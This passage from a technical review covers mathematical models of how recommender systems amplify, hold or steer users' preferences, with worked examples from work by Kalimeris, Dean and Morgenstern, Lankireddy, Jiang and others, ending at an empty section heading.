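$$\pi = \sigma(z) + \gamma\,\alpha(z)\,r(z), \qquad r(z) \approx 2.33\,z\,e^{-z^2}$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user drifts, and $\alpha(z)$ is the smaller of $\sigma(z)$ and $1-\sigma(z)$, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose $\gamma$ = 0.5. For an item with a score of 0.7, the system predicts a 67% chance that the user will like it, but the true probability is 83%. For a score of −0.7, the prediction is 33% and the true probability is 17%. At a score of 2 the two are almost equal, at 88.1% and 88.6%, because people with firm opinions hardly drift.

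The system gets more likes than it predicted for items with positive scores, so it raises those scores. The user's true probability of liking those items then rises above the prediction again. The loop would stop only at a fixed point, a user vector that the system would not change after seeing reactions to its own recommendations.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the item vectors between them cover every dimension (their covariance matrix has full rank), there is only one fixed point. It is the zero vector, at which the system predicts 50% for everything. From any other starting point, the user vector gets longer at every step. The proof writes the expected update as

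$$u_{t+1} = \Big(I + \sum_x c_{t,x}\, x x^\top\Big)\, u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the user vector, $x$ runs over the item vectors and every $c_{t,x}$ is positive. Full rank ensures that this matrix lengthens any vector except zero, so even a very slight initial preference grows.

They ran simulations with 100,000 artificial items, with films from MovieLens and with songs from Yahoo. In every case the user vector grew. The average predicted probability rose towards 1 for items the user liked and fell towards 0 for items they did not. The system also concentrated its recommendations on items that resembled the user's initial preferences. The film and song data supplied only the items and the users' starting points, so these simulations do not test whether real people drift this way.

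The result is amplification, which can occur without collapse. The model does not limit a user's total interest, so a growing taste for comedy does not by itself weaken a separate taste for westerns, and the user could become certain to like both. Amplification removes the difference between liking something a little and liking it a lot. Recommendations can also narrow while the user's other tastes survive.

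A weakness of the model is that it defines the user's true taste in terms of the system's estimate. If the system mistakenly scores an item 0.7, the formula makes the user 83% likely to enjoy it, even if they have never shown interest in it. Curmei and colleagues criticise a model of this kind because its estimates directly affect real preferences, which may get causality wrong.

The same assumption affects the proposed remedies. Kalimeris and colleagues first cut the share of problematic content in the simulated catalogue from 1% to 0.1%. The system still recommended more and more of it to interested users, because similar but acceptable items led towards it. Making the system learn more slowly from each reaction worked better and kept the recommendations more varied. But in this model, slower learning also slows the user's drift by definition, so the remedy might help less if real tastes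 change independently of the system's estimate. The related test on Facebook users, which lowered the ranking of borderline videos, measured exposure and engagement but not taste.

### Choosing from a menu

A recommender usually offers several items and lets the user pick. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, model a system that shows a menu $K$ of several items at each step. The user picks item $i$ with probability

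$$P(i) = \frac{f_i(v)}{\sum_{j \in K} f_j(v)}$$

where $v$ lists the share of the user's past choices that went to each item, and $f_i$ turns this history into a score for item $i$. The functions can take many forms, so whether tastes narrow depends on which ones describe the user.

Suppose every menu contains one comedy and one horror film, the user picks between them in proportion to their genres' scores, and 80% of the user's past choices were comedies. If a genre's score is 0.1 + 0.9 times its share of past choices, the user picks the comedy 75% of the time, so the share of comedies gradually falls towards 50%. If the score is instead 0.1 + 0.9 times the square of the share, the user picks the comedy 83% of the time, and the share of comedies rises until it settles at about 87%. Familiarity makes a genre more appealing under both rules, but the user's choices become more one-sided only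 if the appeal grows fast enough.

A user's history also limits what the system can achieve. Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can guarantee to match the best fixed way of choosing menus in the long run, even if it knows exactly how the user's choices depend on their history. High rewards later may require an early commitment that the system can't undo. They therefore compare their algorithm only with mixtures of items that the system could bring about from any history. As long as every item keeps enough appeal, every sufficiently varied mixture is close to one of these. Keeping users' choices varied can therefore make it easier for a platform to earn good rewards when those users may go down "rabbit holes".

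*Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2023) models a user whose memory fades, so that recent choices count more than old ones. If an item's appeal also grows roughly in proportion to its familiarity, the system can do nearly as well as almost any mixture of items, including very narrow ones. The system can lead a user who gradually forgets into or out of a narrow range of items more easily than one who doesn't.

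### Which assumption produces collapse

| Rule | Long-run effect of narrow, repeated recommendation | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Biased assimilation | Preference converges on the item, or on its opposite if the user disliked it | Yes |
| Attraction | Preference converges on the item, liked or not | Yes |
| Satiation | Enjoyment falls, then recovers after a rest | No |
| Attraction with an anchor | Preference settles between the item and the baseline | Partial |
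| Operant conditioning | Liking rises and falls in cycles | No, but the original taste is lost |
| Acquired taste | Appreciation grows, then gives way to boredom | No, but other tastes never develop |
| Preference amplification | Likes and dislikes become more extreme | Not necessarily |
| Choice from a menu | Depends on how fast appeal grows with familiarity | Sometimes |

Both biased assimilation and the attraction rule produce collapse, so biased assimilation is not essential. Collapse depends on the assumption that the effects of exposure accumulate and nothing pulls the user's taste back. Other tastes disappear as well only if one taste grows at the expense of the rest, which happens under both rules but not in the model of Kalimeris and colleagues.

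The rules differ most clearly after the repetition stops. With satiation or an anchor, the old preference returns by itself. Under biased assimilation or attraction alone, the preference stays where the last recommendation left it unless further recommendations move it.

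## How randomised recommendation can hold or move a preference

Dean and Morgenstern keep a preference in place, even when no item in the catalogue matches it perfectly, by choosing recommendations at random. The system gives each item a fixed probability and draws each recommendation independently. These probabilities determine where the preference settles.

### Balancing two films

Suppose the catalogue contains a pure comedy, (1, 0), and a mixed film, (0.5, 0.87), which is mostly horror with some comedy. With only two genres, an angle is enough to describe a vector of length 1. The comedy is at 0 degrees and the mixed film is at 60. A viewer at 20 degrees has the preference vector (0.94, 0.34), so they like comedy a lot and horror a little.

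With a sensitivity of 0.1, showing the comedy once moves this viewer from 20 degrees to 18.3, and showing the mixed film once moves them from 20 to 22.7. The mixed film moves the viewer further, even though they like it less, because they are already close to the comedy. To hold the viewer at 20 degrees, the system therefore has to show the comedy more often than the mixed film.

For a small sensitivity, an item at an angle $\delta$ from the preference moves it by an amount proportional to $\cos\delta\,\sin\delta$, which equals half of $\sin 2\delta$. The viewer is 20 degrees from the comedy and 40 degrees from the mixed film. If $\alpha$ is the comedy's share of the recommendations, the two effects balance when

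$$\alpha \sin 40^\circ = (1-\alpha)\sin 80^\circ$$

This gives $\alpha$ = 0.605, so the system should show the comedy about 60.5% of the time.

Holding a preference steady results in lower ratings. The viewer's average affinity under this lottery is about 0.87, whereas repeatedly recommending the comedy would soon raise it close to 1 by changing what they like.

### The dominant eigenvector

The same calculation works for any number of items and genres. The update rule adds $\eta_t (p_t^\top q)\,q$ to the preference, which is the same as $\eta_t\, q q^\top p_t$. Here $q q^\top$ is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the product of the item's $i$th and $j$th entries. If the system shows item $q_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, the average update before rescaling is

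$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde p_{t+1}] = (I + \eta_t \Sigma)\,p_t, \qquad \Sigma = \sum_i \alpha_i\, q_i q_i^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. On average, then, the lottery affects the preference only through the matrix $\Sigma$. If the system shows the comedy 70% of the time and the mixed film 30% of the time,

$$\Sigma = 0.7\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + 0.3\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 0.43\\ 0.43 & 0.75\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.775 & 0.13\\ 0.13 & 0.225\end{pmatrix}$$

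An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks but keeps on the same line, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which its length changes. This matrix has an eigenvector at 12.6 degrees with eigenvalue 0.80 and another at right angles to it with eigenvalue 0.20. The first is called the dominant eigenvector, $v_1$, because it has the larger eigenvalue.

Any preference is the sum of a part along $v_1$ and a part at right angles to it. The average recommendation multiplies the part along $v_1$ by $1 + 0.80\,\eta_t$ and the other part by $1 + 0.20\,\eta_t$. After rescaling, the part along $v_1$ makes up a larger share of the preference. Over many repetitions, this pulls the preference to 12.6 degrees. The speed depends on the eigengap, the difference $\lambda_1 - \lambda_2$ between the two largest eigenvalues, which is about 0.61 here.

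The preference ends up closer to the comedy than a weighted average of the two film vectors would be. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, that average has a direction of 17 degrees.

### Items that do not blend

A lottery need not produce a blend. Replace the mixed film with a pure horror film, (0, 1), at right angles to the comedy, and keep the 70–30 split. The matrix is now

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0\\ 0 & 0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

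and its dominant eigenvector is the comedy itself. The preference collapses onto the film the system shows more often, although horror makes up 30% of what the viewer sees.

With a constant sensitivity of 0.1, each comedy multiplies the ratio of the viewer's comedy entry to their horror entry by 1.1, and each horror film divides it by 1.1. After 70 comedies and 30 horror films in any order, the ratio has grown by a factor of $1.1^{40}$, or about 45. A viewer who initially liked both genres equally now has almost no interest in horror. Two items at right angles have nothing in common, so a preference for one can grow only at the other's expense. The mixed film avoids this because it contains some comedy, so the comedy lover already partly likes it.

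If the system shows the two pure films equally often, the eigenvalues are tied, so no direction is dominant. According to MIT lecture slides on this kind of update, the limit then depends on the starting point. With random draws and falling sensitivity, the limit also depends on which films appear early, while the viewer's taste is still easy to move.

### Oja's method

A run of comedies can push an individual's preference off course, so the average update does not prove that the preference converges. To prove convergence, Dean and Morgenstern use principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising data. The first principal component is the direction in which the data vary most, or in which their mean square is largest if they are not centred on zero. It is the dominant eigenvector of a matrix built the same way as $\Sigma$.

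*A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer* (Oja, 1982) describes a model neuron that finds this direction by itself. The neuron's output is the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by a connection strength. After computing the output, the neuron changes each strength in proportion to the product of that connection's input and the output, then rescales the vector of strengths to length 1. This is the same as the preference update, with the connection strengths in place of the preference, the inputs in place of the item and the output in place of the affinity. Oja justified the rescaling in a similar way, by supposing that connections compete for a limited resource.

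Statisticians now use Oja's rule for streaming principal component analysis, in which an algorithm processes each data point once without storing it. This saves memory when the data have many dimensions (Huang, Niles-Weed and Ward, 2021, *Streaming k-PCA*). The algorithm's current guess moves a little towards or away from each new data point, as a user's preference moves with each recommendation.

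Oja showed that the connection strengths converge to the dominant eigenvector if the learning rate falls suitably, for example in proportion to $1/t$. With this schedule, the learning rates have an infinite sum, so the connection strengths can move as far as they need to, but the squares of the rates have a finite sum, so the random errors eventually die out. In Oja's averaged version of the rule, the connection strengths converge to $v_1$ if their initial inner product with $v_1$ is positive, and to $-v_1$ if it is negative.

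The analogy with streaming statistics is limited in an important way, because the engineer of a recommender system chooses the items but can't set the learning rate, which is the user's sensitivity. In streaming statistics, the data are given and the engineer chooses the learning rate.

### Choosing the probabilities

To hold a preference in place, the designer has to find probabilities that make the initial preference $p_0$ the dominant eigenvector. The same procedure works for any target $v$:

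1. Write the target as a sum of item vectors, each multiplied by a weight $w_i$ that is zero or positive.
2. Divide each weight by the size of the item's affinity with the target, $|q_i^\top v|$.
3. Scale the results so that they add up to 1.

For the viewer at 20 degrees, the target is 0.74 times the comedy plus 0.39 times the mixed film. Dividing these weights by the films' affinities with the target, 0.94 and 0.77, gives 0.79 and 0.52. Scaled to sum to 1, these again give the comedy a probability of 60.5%. The division compensates for the smaller effect that an item the user likes less has on their preference at each showing.

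The first step is possible only if the target lies in the cone of the items, the set of all vectors that such sums can produce. If the target has a negative affinity with an item, Dean and Morgenstern replace the item with its opposite in this calculation, since both have the same effect on a preference. On their conference poster, they give a weaker requirement, that the target be some combination of the items the user likes, with negative weights allowed. This is not enough, because a catalogue with films at 40 and 60 degrees meets it for a viewer at 20 degrees, but every lottery over those two films pulls the viewer to somewhere between 40 and 60.

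The cone condition makes the target an eigenvector, but not necessarily the dominant one. Suppose the films are at 0 and 120 degrees and the target is at 60. An even lottery gives the target an eigenvalue of 0.25 and the direction at right angles to it an eigenvalue of 0.75. A viewer exactly at the target would stay there if every recommendation had the average effect. But the first random draw moves them off it, and the lottery then tends to push them further away until they like one film and dislike the other.

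Dean and Morgenstern therefore add a dominance condition that no other eigenvalue is larger than the target's. Computers can check both conditions efficiently. Their quick test for dominance is very strict, and even the 60.5% lottery fails it. A more useful shortcut follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem on matrices without negative entries. If no two items in the lottery are more than 90 degrees apart, any target that meets the cone condition also meets the dominance condition.

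Dominance still allows a tie, as when the two pure films are shown equally often. Dean and Morgenstern therefore choose the lottery with the largest eigengap among those that meet both conditions, because a larger eigengap brings the preference back faster after each random push. They find this lottery by semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation that standard software can carry out.

For example, suppose the catalogue also has a film at 30 degrees. The system could hold the viewer at 20 degrees with the original two films, for an eigengap of 0.53. But showing the comedy 35% of the time and the new film 65% holds the same taste with an eigengap of 0.88, so the optimisation would drop the film at 60 degrees. The viewer's average affinity also rises, from 0.87 to 0.97. The system can therefore hold a person's taste more firmly, and with a smaller loss in ratings, when the catalogue has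 more films near that taste.

### What the guarantee requires

Jain, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Streaming PCA*, describe it as well known that Oja's method converges eventually, but say that proving how quickly it does so has been hard. Dean and Morgenstern take their rate from Huang and colleagues. For a sensitivity of $\eta_t = \eta/(t+s)$, the result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

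$$\sin^2\theta_t \le \frac{4e^2(s+2)}{t+s+1}$$

at every step $t$ up to $T$, where $\theta_t$ is the angle between the preference and $v_1$. The left-hand side is zero when the preference is exactly at the target or its opposite. The result has three conditions:

- The preference starts within 45 degrees of $v_1$.
- The step constant $\eta$ is at least $8/(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)$.
- The offset $s$ is at least $1 + 2C^2\eta^2M^2\log(2CMT\eta/\delta)$, where $M$ measures how widely the items are spread and $C$ is a fixed number just below 175.

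The viewer at 20 degrees meets the first condition, since their preference starts at the target. With the original two films, the eigengap is 0.53, so $\eta$ must be at least about 15, or 16 if it has to be a whole number. $M$ is 0.77, and a 95% guarantee then requires an offset of roughly 300 million.

Even then, the bound is uninformative until $t$ is almost 29 times $s$, or about 9 billion recommendations. Before that, the right-hand side is at least 1, which the left-hand side can never exceed. Someone who saw 100 recommendations a day would need about 250,000 years to see 9 billion. Dean and Morgenstern's bound on the regret for stationary preferences only becomes informative after about 60 billion recommendations.

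These conditions also restrict which users the guarantee covers. With $\eta$ = 16 and an offset of 300 million, the sensitivity starts at about 0.00000005. Even 10,000 comedies in a row would reduce such a user's taste for horror relative to comedy by only about 0.05%. So in this example, the guarantee applies only to people whose preferences are in little danger of collapsing. Because the eigengap can't exceed 1, no lottery satisfies the conditions for someone whose $\eta$ is below 8.

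Dean and Morgenstern suggest that the conditions could be relaxed with a warm-up, in which the system first repeats one item near the target. This reduces the user's sensitivity before the lottery starts, which has the same effect as a larger offset. But if the aim is to leave a preference alone, the warm-up is counterproductive, because hundreds of millions of repetitions would collapse the preference onto the repeated item, and the lottery would then have to undo the collapse.

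Large steps are often needed in this field. *Streaming PCA* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Jain and colleagues' paper, says that the fast $1/t$ rate requires a step constant at least on the order of one divided by the eigengap. Statisticians rarely know the eigengap in advance, which Huang and colleagues call a serious limitation in practice. A recommender's designer knows the eigengap because they chose the lottery, but they can't change the user's sensitivity to suit it.

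But the bound is very loose, and the lottery can work long before the proof applies. Suppose the viewer's sensitivity starts at 0.1 and falls as $1/(t+10)$, so that $\eta$ is 1 and $s$ is 10. A linear approximation, accurate for small departures from the target, gives a typical error of about 4 degrees after 10 recommendations, 3 degrees after 100 and 1.4 degrees after 1,000. A viewer who saw only the comedy would eventually be 20 degrees from where they started.

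### Constant sensitivity and missed targets

If sensitivity stays constant, the preference keeps wandering around the target, because the thousandth recommendation moves it as much as the first would have. Dean and Morgenstern say that if the sensitivity is small enough, one can still show that the preference probably comes close to the target at some point, though it may not stay there.

For the viewer at 20 degrees, the same approximation gives a typical error of about 7 degrees at a sensitivity of 0.1, and about 2 degrees at 0.01. Over 1,000 recommendations at a sensitivity of 0.1, the regret for stationary preferences is about 7 with the lottery and about 60 if the system always shows the comedy, which is the closest match. But both figures grow in proportion to time, so the logarithmic regret that Dean and Morgenstern prove does not hold at constant sensitivity.

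Regret also grows in proportion to time if the lottery has the wrong target. The bound for falling sensitivity is

$$R(T) \le 4e^2(s+2)\left(1+\log\frac{T+s}{s}\right) + T\,\|v_1 - p_0\|$$

The last term disappears only if the dominant eigenvector equals the initial preference. If the two are 5 degrees apart, this term adds 87 for every 1,000 recommendations. The actual long-run loss is smaller but also keeps growing, by $1-\cos 5^\circ$ per recommendation, or about 4 per 1,000.

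For this bound, Dean and Morgenstern also require that no two items in the lottery are more than 90 degrees apart, and that none is more than 90 degrees from the target or the initial preference. Otherwise the preference could converge on the exact opposite of the target, which has the same eigenvalue. The requirement also prevents a system from holding a preference by showing items the user dislikes. Without it, a system could hold the comedy lover at (0.8, −0.6) by showing the pure comedy and the pure horror film equally often. The two effects would balance on average, but the viewer would dislike half the films they saw.

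### Finding the preference to preserve

The lottery requires $p_0$, which a system normally has to estimate from ratings, but every item it shows also changes the preference. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the items shown cover every dimension of taste, the ratings are "locally invertible", meaning that no other starting preference close to the true one would have produced the same ratings. Their proof assumes a known sensitivity and noise-free ratings.

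Under these assumptions, the system can recover the starting preference completely. After an item with rating $y$, the update rule divides the preference by $\sqrt{1+(2\eta+\eta^2)y^2}$, which the system can calculate from the rating. It can therefore undo each rescaling and solve for the starting preference with ordinary linear algebra.

The comedy lover has the preference vector (0.8, −0.6) and a sensitivity of 0.1. They rate the pure comedy 0.8, which gives the system the first entry. The comedy then multiplies that entry by 1.1, and rescaling divides the whole vector by 1.065. They next rate the horror comedy from the earlier examples, (0.6, 0.8), at 0.045. The system multiplies this rating by 1.065 to undo the rescaling and gets 0.048. The second entry therefore satisfies 0.6 × 1.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × $p_2$ = 0.048, which gives $p_2$ = −0.6.

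In one special case, the system itself can also undo the change. If sensitivity is constant and the system shows the pure comedy followed by the pure horror film, each film multiplies its own entry by 1.1. Rescaling then returns the preference exactly to its starting point. The system could therefore measure a taste without lasting effect by showing items at right angles to one another in turn, provided that the catalogue contains such items and the user watches them all.

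Real ratings are noisy, and more ratings mean more changes to the preference. An error in one rating also affects every later correction. For noisy ratings, Dean and Morgenstern suggest adapting Newton's method, which improves a guess step by step, but they leave the algorithm's design and analysis to future work.

Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024) later made progress on a related problem in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*. They study systems in which each input both changes a hidden state and determines what the observer can measure, with recommendations as an example. They give the system random inputs and use regression to learn how its responses depend on past inputs. The error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as many observations. With vectors of 20 entries and a memory of ten recommendations,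 the method has to estimate 4,000 numbers.

This recovers the rule by which the state changes but not the initial state, which the model sets to zero, so it doesn't solve Dean and Morgenstern's problem. The model also assumes that the effect of the past fades, so any initial taste would eventually disappear. It can represent the attraction rule but not biased assimilation. The 2026 tutorial *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* extends the result to more general measurements but still assumes that the past fades. It calls relaxing this assumption an open question, even for effects that persist without growing.

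Learning a preference and controlling it can also conflict. In standard control problems with linear measurements, the best approach is to estimate the hidden state as well as possible and then act as if the estimate were correct. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* that this is not the best approach when the input affects the measurement. In one of their examples, the standard method's input cancels the measurement completely, so the controller learns nothing from it. A recommender trying to preserve a taste could face a similar trade-off, because the items that best hold the estimated taste may reveal little about whether the estimate is right.

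*Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) describes a more practical system. It uses a neural network to estimate users' hidden opinions from their clicks, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, to estimate how those opinions respond to recommendations. The system waits until opinions have nearly settled before it changes its recommendations. It also has to vary its recommendations enough to learn from the responses, so the method requires some disturbance.

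### Preserving and steering with the same lottery

Dean and Morgenstern's method brings a preference to any target that meets the cone and dominance conditions with a positive eigengap. If the designer enters the initial preference as the target, the lottery preserves it. If the designer enters any other feasible target, the lottery steers the user there. With the comedy and the mixed film, the choices include:

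| Share of comedies | Where the preference settles | Eigengap |
|---|---|---|
| 74.2% | 10° | 0.65 |
| 60.5% | 20° | 0.53 |
| 50% | 30° | 0.50 |
| 39.5% | 40° | 0.53 |
| 25.8% | 50° | 0.65 |

Reducing the comedy's share from 60.5% to 39.5% turns a lottery that preserves the viewer's taste at 20 degrees into one that moves it to 40. With a constant sensitivity of 0.1, the average update brings the viewer to about 35 degrees after 30 recommendations and 38 after 50. Both lotteries show the viewer an unpredictable mix of the same two films, so no one can tell from the randomness alone whether the system is preserving their taste or changing it. The lottery also has to be personal, because one that holds a viewer at 20 degrees pulls a viewer at 50 degrees to 20.

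The catalogue limits where the system can hold or move a viewer's preference. Lotteries over the comedy and the mixed film can bring a viewer who starts between them to any taste between 0 and 60 degrees, but no lottery over these films can hold a viewer at −10. Showing only the comedy comes closest, and it leaves the viewer 10 degrees from where they started.

In Agarwal and Brown's menu model, a system that draws menus at random can reach only weighted averages of the mixtures of choices that each menu would produce. If a user finds three genres equally appealing and every menu offers two of them, the system can bring about any mixture in which no genre exceeds half of the user's choices. If the genres' appeal changes with the user's history, the set of reachable mixtures changes too. In their later work on fading memory, Agarwal and Brown prove that if the memory is short and the appeal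 can depend on history in any smooth way, no algorithm that has to learn this dependence can guarantee to match even the best mixture reachable from every history.

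## How the amount of exploration decides where preferences settle

The lotteries that Dean and Morgenstern design have fixed probabilities, calculated in advance from the user's known taste. Most recommenders have to learn the user's taste while they recommend, so their probabilities change as ratings come in. Lankireddy and colleagues study a recommender that learns this way and assumes the user's taste is fixed when it is actually changing.

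### A system that learns while the user changes

The system keeps an estimate $\theta$ of the user's preference vector. It shows item $k$, which has the vector $q_k$, with probability

$$\pi_k(\theta) = \frac{\exp(a\,q_k^\top\theta)}{\sum_j \exp(a\,q_j^\top\theta)}$$

This formula is called softmax, and $a$ is the exploitation parameter. Suppose the system chooses between two films and estimates the user's affinity at 0.3 for one and −0.3 for the other. With $a$ = 0, it shows each film half the time. With $a$ = 2, it shows the better match 77% of the time, and with $a$ = 10, 99.8% of the time.

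After each rating, the system refits $\theta$ by linear regression on all the ratings so far, weighting them equally. The user follows the attraction rule, with a sensitivity that falls roughly as $\rho/t$, where $\rho$ measures how fast the taste changes relative to the estimate.

Because both kinds of step shrink over time, the random fluctuations average out. The long-run behaviour then follows a pair of differential equations:

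$$\dot p = \rho\,\big(W\pi(\theta) - p\big), \qquad \dot\theta = M\,(p - \theta)$$

The columns of the matrix $W$ are the item vectors, so $W\pi(\theta)$ is their average, weighted by how often the system shows each item. In the first equation, the taste moves towards this average, and in the second, the estimate moves towards the taste. The matrix $M$ depends on past and present recommendations and approaches the identity as they settle. Time in these equations is the logarithm of the number of recommendations, so that number grows about 2.7-fold with each unit of time.

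Both movements stop when the estimate equals the taste and the taste equals the average recommendation. Calling this common value $y$, the condition is

$$y = W\pi(y)$$

If $a$ is zero, the right-hand side is the plain average of the catalogue, and every user's preferences settle there, whatever they liked at first. If $a$ is very large, the system shows only the item with the highest estimated affinity, and the user's preferences converge on that item. Several end points are then possible, and the user's early behaviour determines which one they reach.

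The estimate matches the user's taste at all these end points, even though it was calculated on the false assumption that the taste was fixed. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that the system has learned what the user originally liked.

### Two items and a threshold

The simplest case has a taste that is a single number and a catalogue with a light comedy at +1 and a bleak drama at −1. The condition becomes

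$$y = \tanh(ay)$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1, and here its slope at zero is $a$. The curve meets the straight line $y$ only at zero when $a$ is at most 1, and also at one positive and one negative point when $a$ is greater than 1.

| Exploitation parameter | Where taste settles | Share of recommendations that match it | Average affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | no preferred film | 0 |
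| 1.1 | ±0.50 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 | 93% | 0.74 |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 98% | 0.92 |
| 3 | ±0.995 | 99.7% | 0.99 |

Zero still satisfies the equation when $a$ is above 1, but it is no longer stable. Take a viewer whose taste is 0.1, and suppose the system has estimated it correctly. With $a$ = 2, the average recommendation is tanh(0.2), or about 0.2, which pulls the viewer further towards comedy. With $a$ = 0.5, the average recommendation is only 0.05, which pulls them back towards zero. (Lankireddy and colleagues state that every solution is stable, but their proof leaves out how the recommendation probabilities respond to a change in the estimate.)

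Chance can decide which of the two outer end points a viewer's taste reaches. The estimate starts at zero, so the first recommendation is equally likely to be the comedy or the drama for every value of $a$. If the sensitivity is $1/(t+1)$, the viewer's taste is the average of their initial taste and all the films they have seen. Someone who starts at 0.3 moves to 0.65 if the first film is the comedy and to −0.35 if it is the drama. If the sensitivity is $1/(t+10)$, the initial taste counts as much as ten films, so early luck matters less.

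A viewer who starts with a taste of 0.3 ends up at zero under strong exploration ($a$ = 0.5) and near +0.96 or −0.96 under strong exploitation ($a$ = 2). Setting $a$ to about 1.03 would put the end points at ±0.3, but a viewer who started at 0.5 would need about 1.10. Under the attraction rule, the long-run taste is the average of what the user sees, so the mix of recommendations has to match a taste to preserve it. For the viewer at 0.3, that means showing the comedy 65% of the time.

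### Why the threshold depends on the catalogue

Lankireddy and colleagues show that the solutions for a larger catalogue are the points where the following function is flat:

$$\sum_k e^{a\|q_k\|^2/2}\; e^{-a\|y-q_k\|^2/2}$$

If all the items have the same length, this is a sum of equally tall bell curves, one centred on each item. Its peaks are the stable end points. When $a$ is small, the curves are wide and merge into a single peak. As $a$ grows, they narrow, and separate peaks appear near individual items or groups of similar items. In the two-film example, the point zero changes from a peak to a dip when $a$ passes 1.

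The more similar two items are, the larger $a$ must be before their peaks separate. In a catalogue of two items whose vectors have equal length, the threshold is 4 divided by the squared distance between them. That is 1 for the films at +1 and −1, and 2 for the pure comedy at (1, 0) and the pure horror film at (0, 1). For the pure comedy and an even mixture at (0.71, 0.71), it is about 6.8. A value of $a$ that is strong exploitation in one catalogue may therefore be mild in another.

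In one simulation, the catalogue contains both pure films and the even mixture, and three users start at (0.2, 0.7), (0.7, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.8). With $a$ = 7, all three converge on the same point. Solving the equation puts this point at about (0.66, 0.66), close to the mixed film. With $a$ = 8, the users converge on different points, and there are three stable end points, at about (0.94, 0.14), (0.67, 0.67) and (0.14, 0.94).

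Lankireddy and colleagues also prove that there is only one end point whenever $a$ is less than $2/\|W\|^2$, where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For the films at +1 and −1, this bound equals the exact threshold, 1. The bound is also 1 for the three-film catalogue, but the simulation there still has a single end point when $a$ is 7. Meeting the condition therefore guarantees a single end point, but can require much more exploration than is needed.

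The relative speed $\rho$ changes the path but not the set of possible end points. In simulations with $\rho$ = 0.01, the estimate follows the taste closely. With $\rho$ = 10, the taste changes faster than the system can track, so the estimate and the taste take very different paths, but they still arrive at the same point.

### When users share a system

Real recommenders pool data across users. In the multi-user version of the model, each user has a description vector, and one shared set of parameters turns these descriptions into estimated tastes. A rating from one person therefore changes what the system recommends to people with similar descriptions.

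Frequent users have the most influence. In one simulation, users 1 and 3 have almost identical descriptions. When users 1 and 2 each make 49% of the visits and user 3 makes 2%, the system has too little data to tell user 3 from user 1, so it gives them similar recommendations and their tastes become the same. If user 3 makes 49% of the visits and user 2 makes 2%, the system learns to tell users 1 and 3 apart, and their tastes end up different.

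Pooling can also make users' tastes more alike. In a simulation of 100 users with random descriptions, about 70 end up with the same favourite item. Lankireddy and colleagues then restrict the descriptions so that the system can learn everyone's taste accurately, in practice by adding the same constant entry to each description. With this change, all 100 users end up with the same favourite. The estimates can become accurate because the tastes have become simple enough for the shared parameters to describe.

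### Slowing a change and preventing it

In the softmax model, tastes stay within the range of the catalogue. Jiang and colleagues instead let a user's interest in each item rise or fall without limit, and they ask how quickly it leaves its starting point. If $\mu_t$ lists the user's interests at time $t$, those interests are degenerate when the distance

$$\|\mu_t - \mu_0\|$$

can become arbitrarily large. Degeneracy is weak if the distance keeps reaching new extremes but may shrink in between, and strong if it grows for good.

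Repeating an item indefinitely provably leads to at least weak degeneracy under mild conditions. The conditions are that each showing has some chance of increasing interest when interest is above a certain level, and some chance of reducing it when interest is below that level. For example, if interest grows by 1% with each showing, it is 2.7 times as high after 100 showings and continues to grow. If each showing instead brings interest part of the way back to a fixed level, interest settles there, and no recommender can make it degenerate.

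In the main simulation, the system shows five of 100 items at each step. A click changes the user's interest in an item by a fixed amount of up to 0.01, and passing the item over changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. Degeneration is fastest when the system is given information on which items clicks reinforce most. It is second fastest with an "oracle" that is given the user's exact current interests and shows the top five items. It is slower with Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms, because they explore, and slowest with uniformly random recommendation.

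An accurate model speeds up the process because it picks the items the user is most likely to click, and for many items a click raises interest further. Random recommendation spreads the showings over all 100 items without reducing their number. If every item had the same step size, random recommendation would be about 4.5 times slower than the oracle under the long-run approximation by Jiang and colleagues, but the sum of the changes across all items would be the same for both. Randomness helps here by preventing a few interests from changing a great deal.

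When Jiang and colleagues add a little noise to the oracle's scores, degeneration speeds up because the system finds items that reinforce themselves faster than its original five. Larger amounts of noise slow degeneration down.

To prevent degeneration altogether, the system must show each item only a finite number of times, so it needs a constant supply of new ones. Jiang and colleagues test this with a catalogue that starts at 100 items and grows over 10,000 steps. If the catalogue grows with the square root of time, to 600 items, degeneration appears to stop under random recommendation and UCB, but not under Thompson sampling. If it grows in proportion to time, to 50,100 items, degeneration stops under Thompson sampling too. Degeneration continues under both systems with perfect knowledge, however fast the catalogue grows.

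The result for square-root growth of the catalogue is better described as a long delay. Under random recommendation, each original item appears about 130 times in 10,000 steps, compared with 500 times in a fixed catalogue, and the count keeps rising without limit. With proportional growth, each original item appears only about six times, but this count also never stops rising, though very slowly. A guarantee would need an explicit cap on how often each item is shown.

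The new items also have to differ in kind from the old ones. Jiang and colleagues treat items as independent, so in their model a user's interest in a new comedy doesn't depend on the comedies they have already seen. In the vector models, a new comedy may have the same effect as repeating an old one. A service that adds thousands of similar videos a day would therefore formally meet the condition without protecting users' tastes.

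### Randomness when the original opinion keeps its pull

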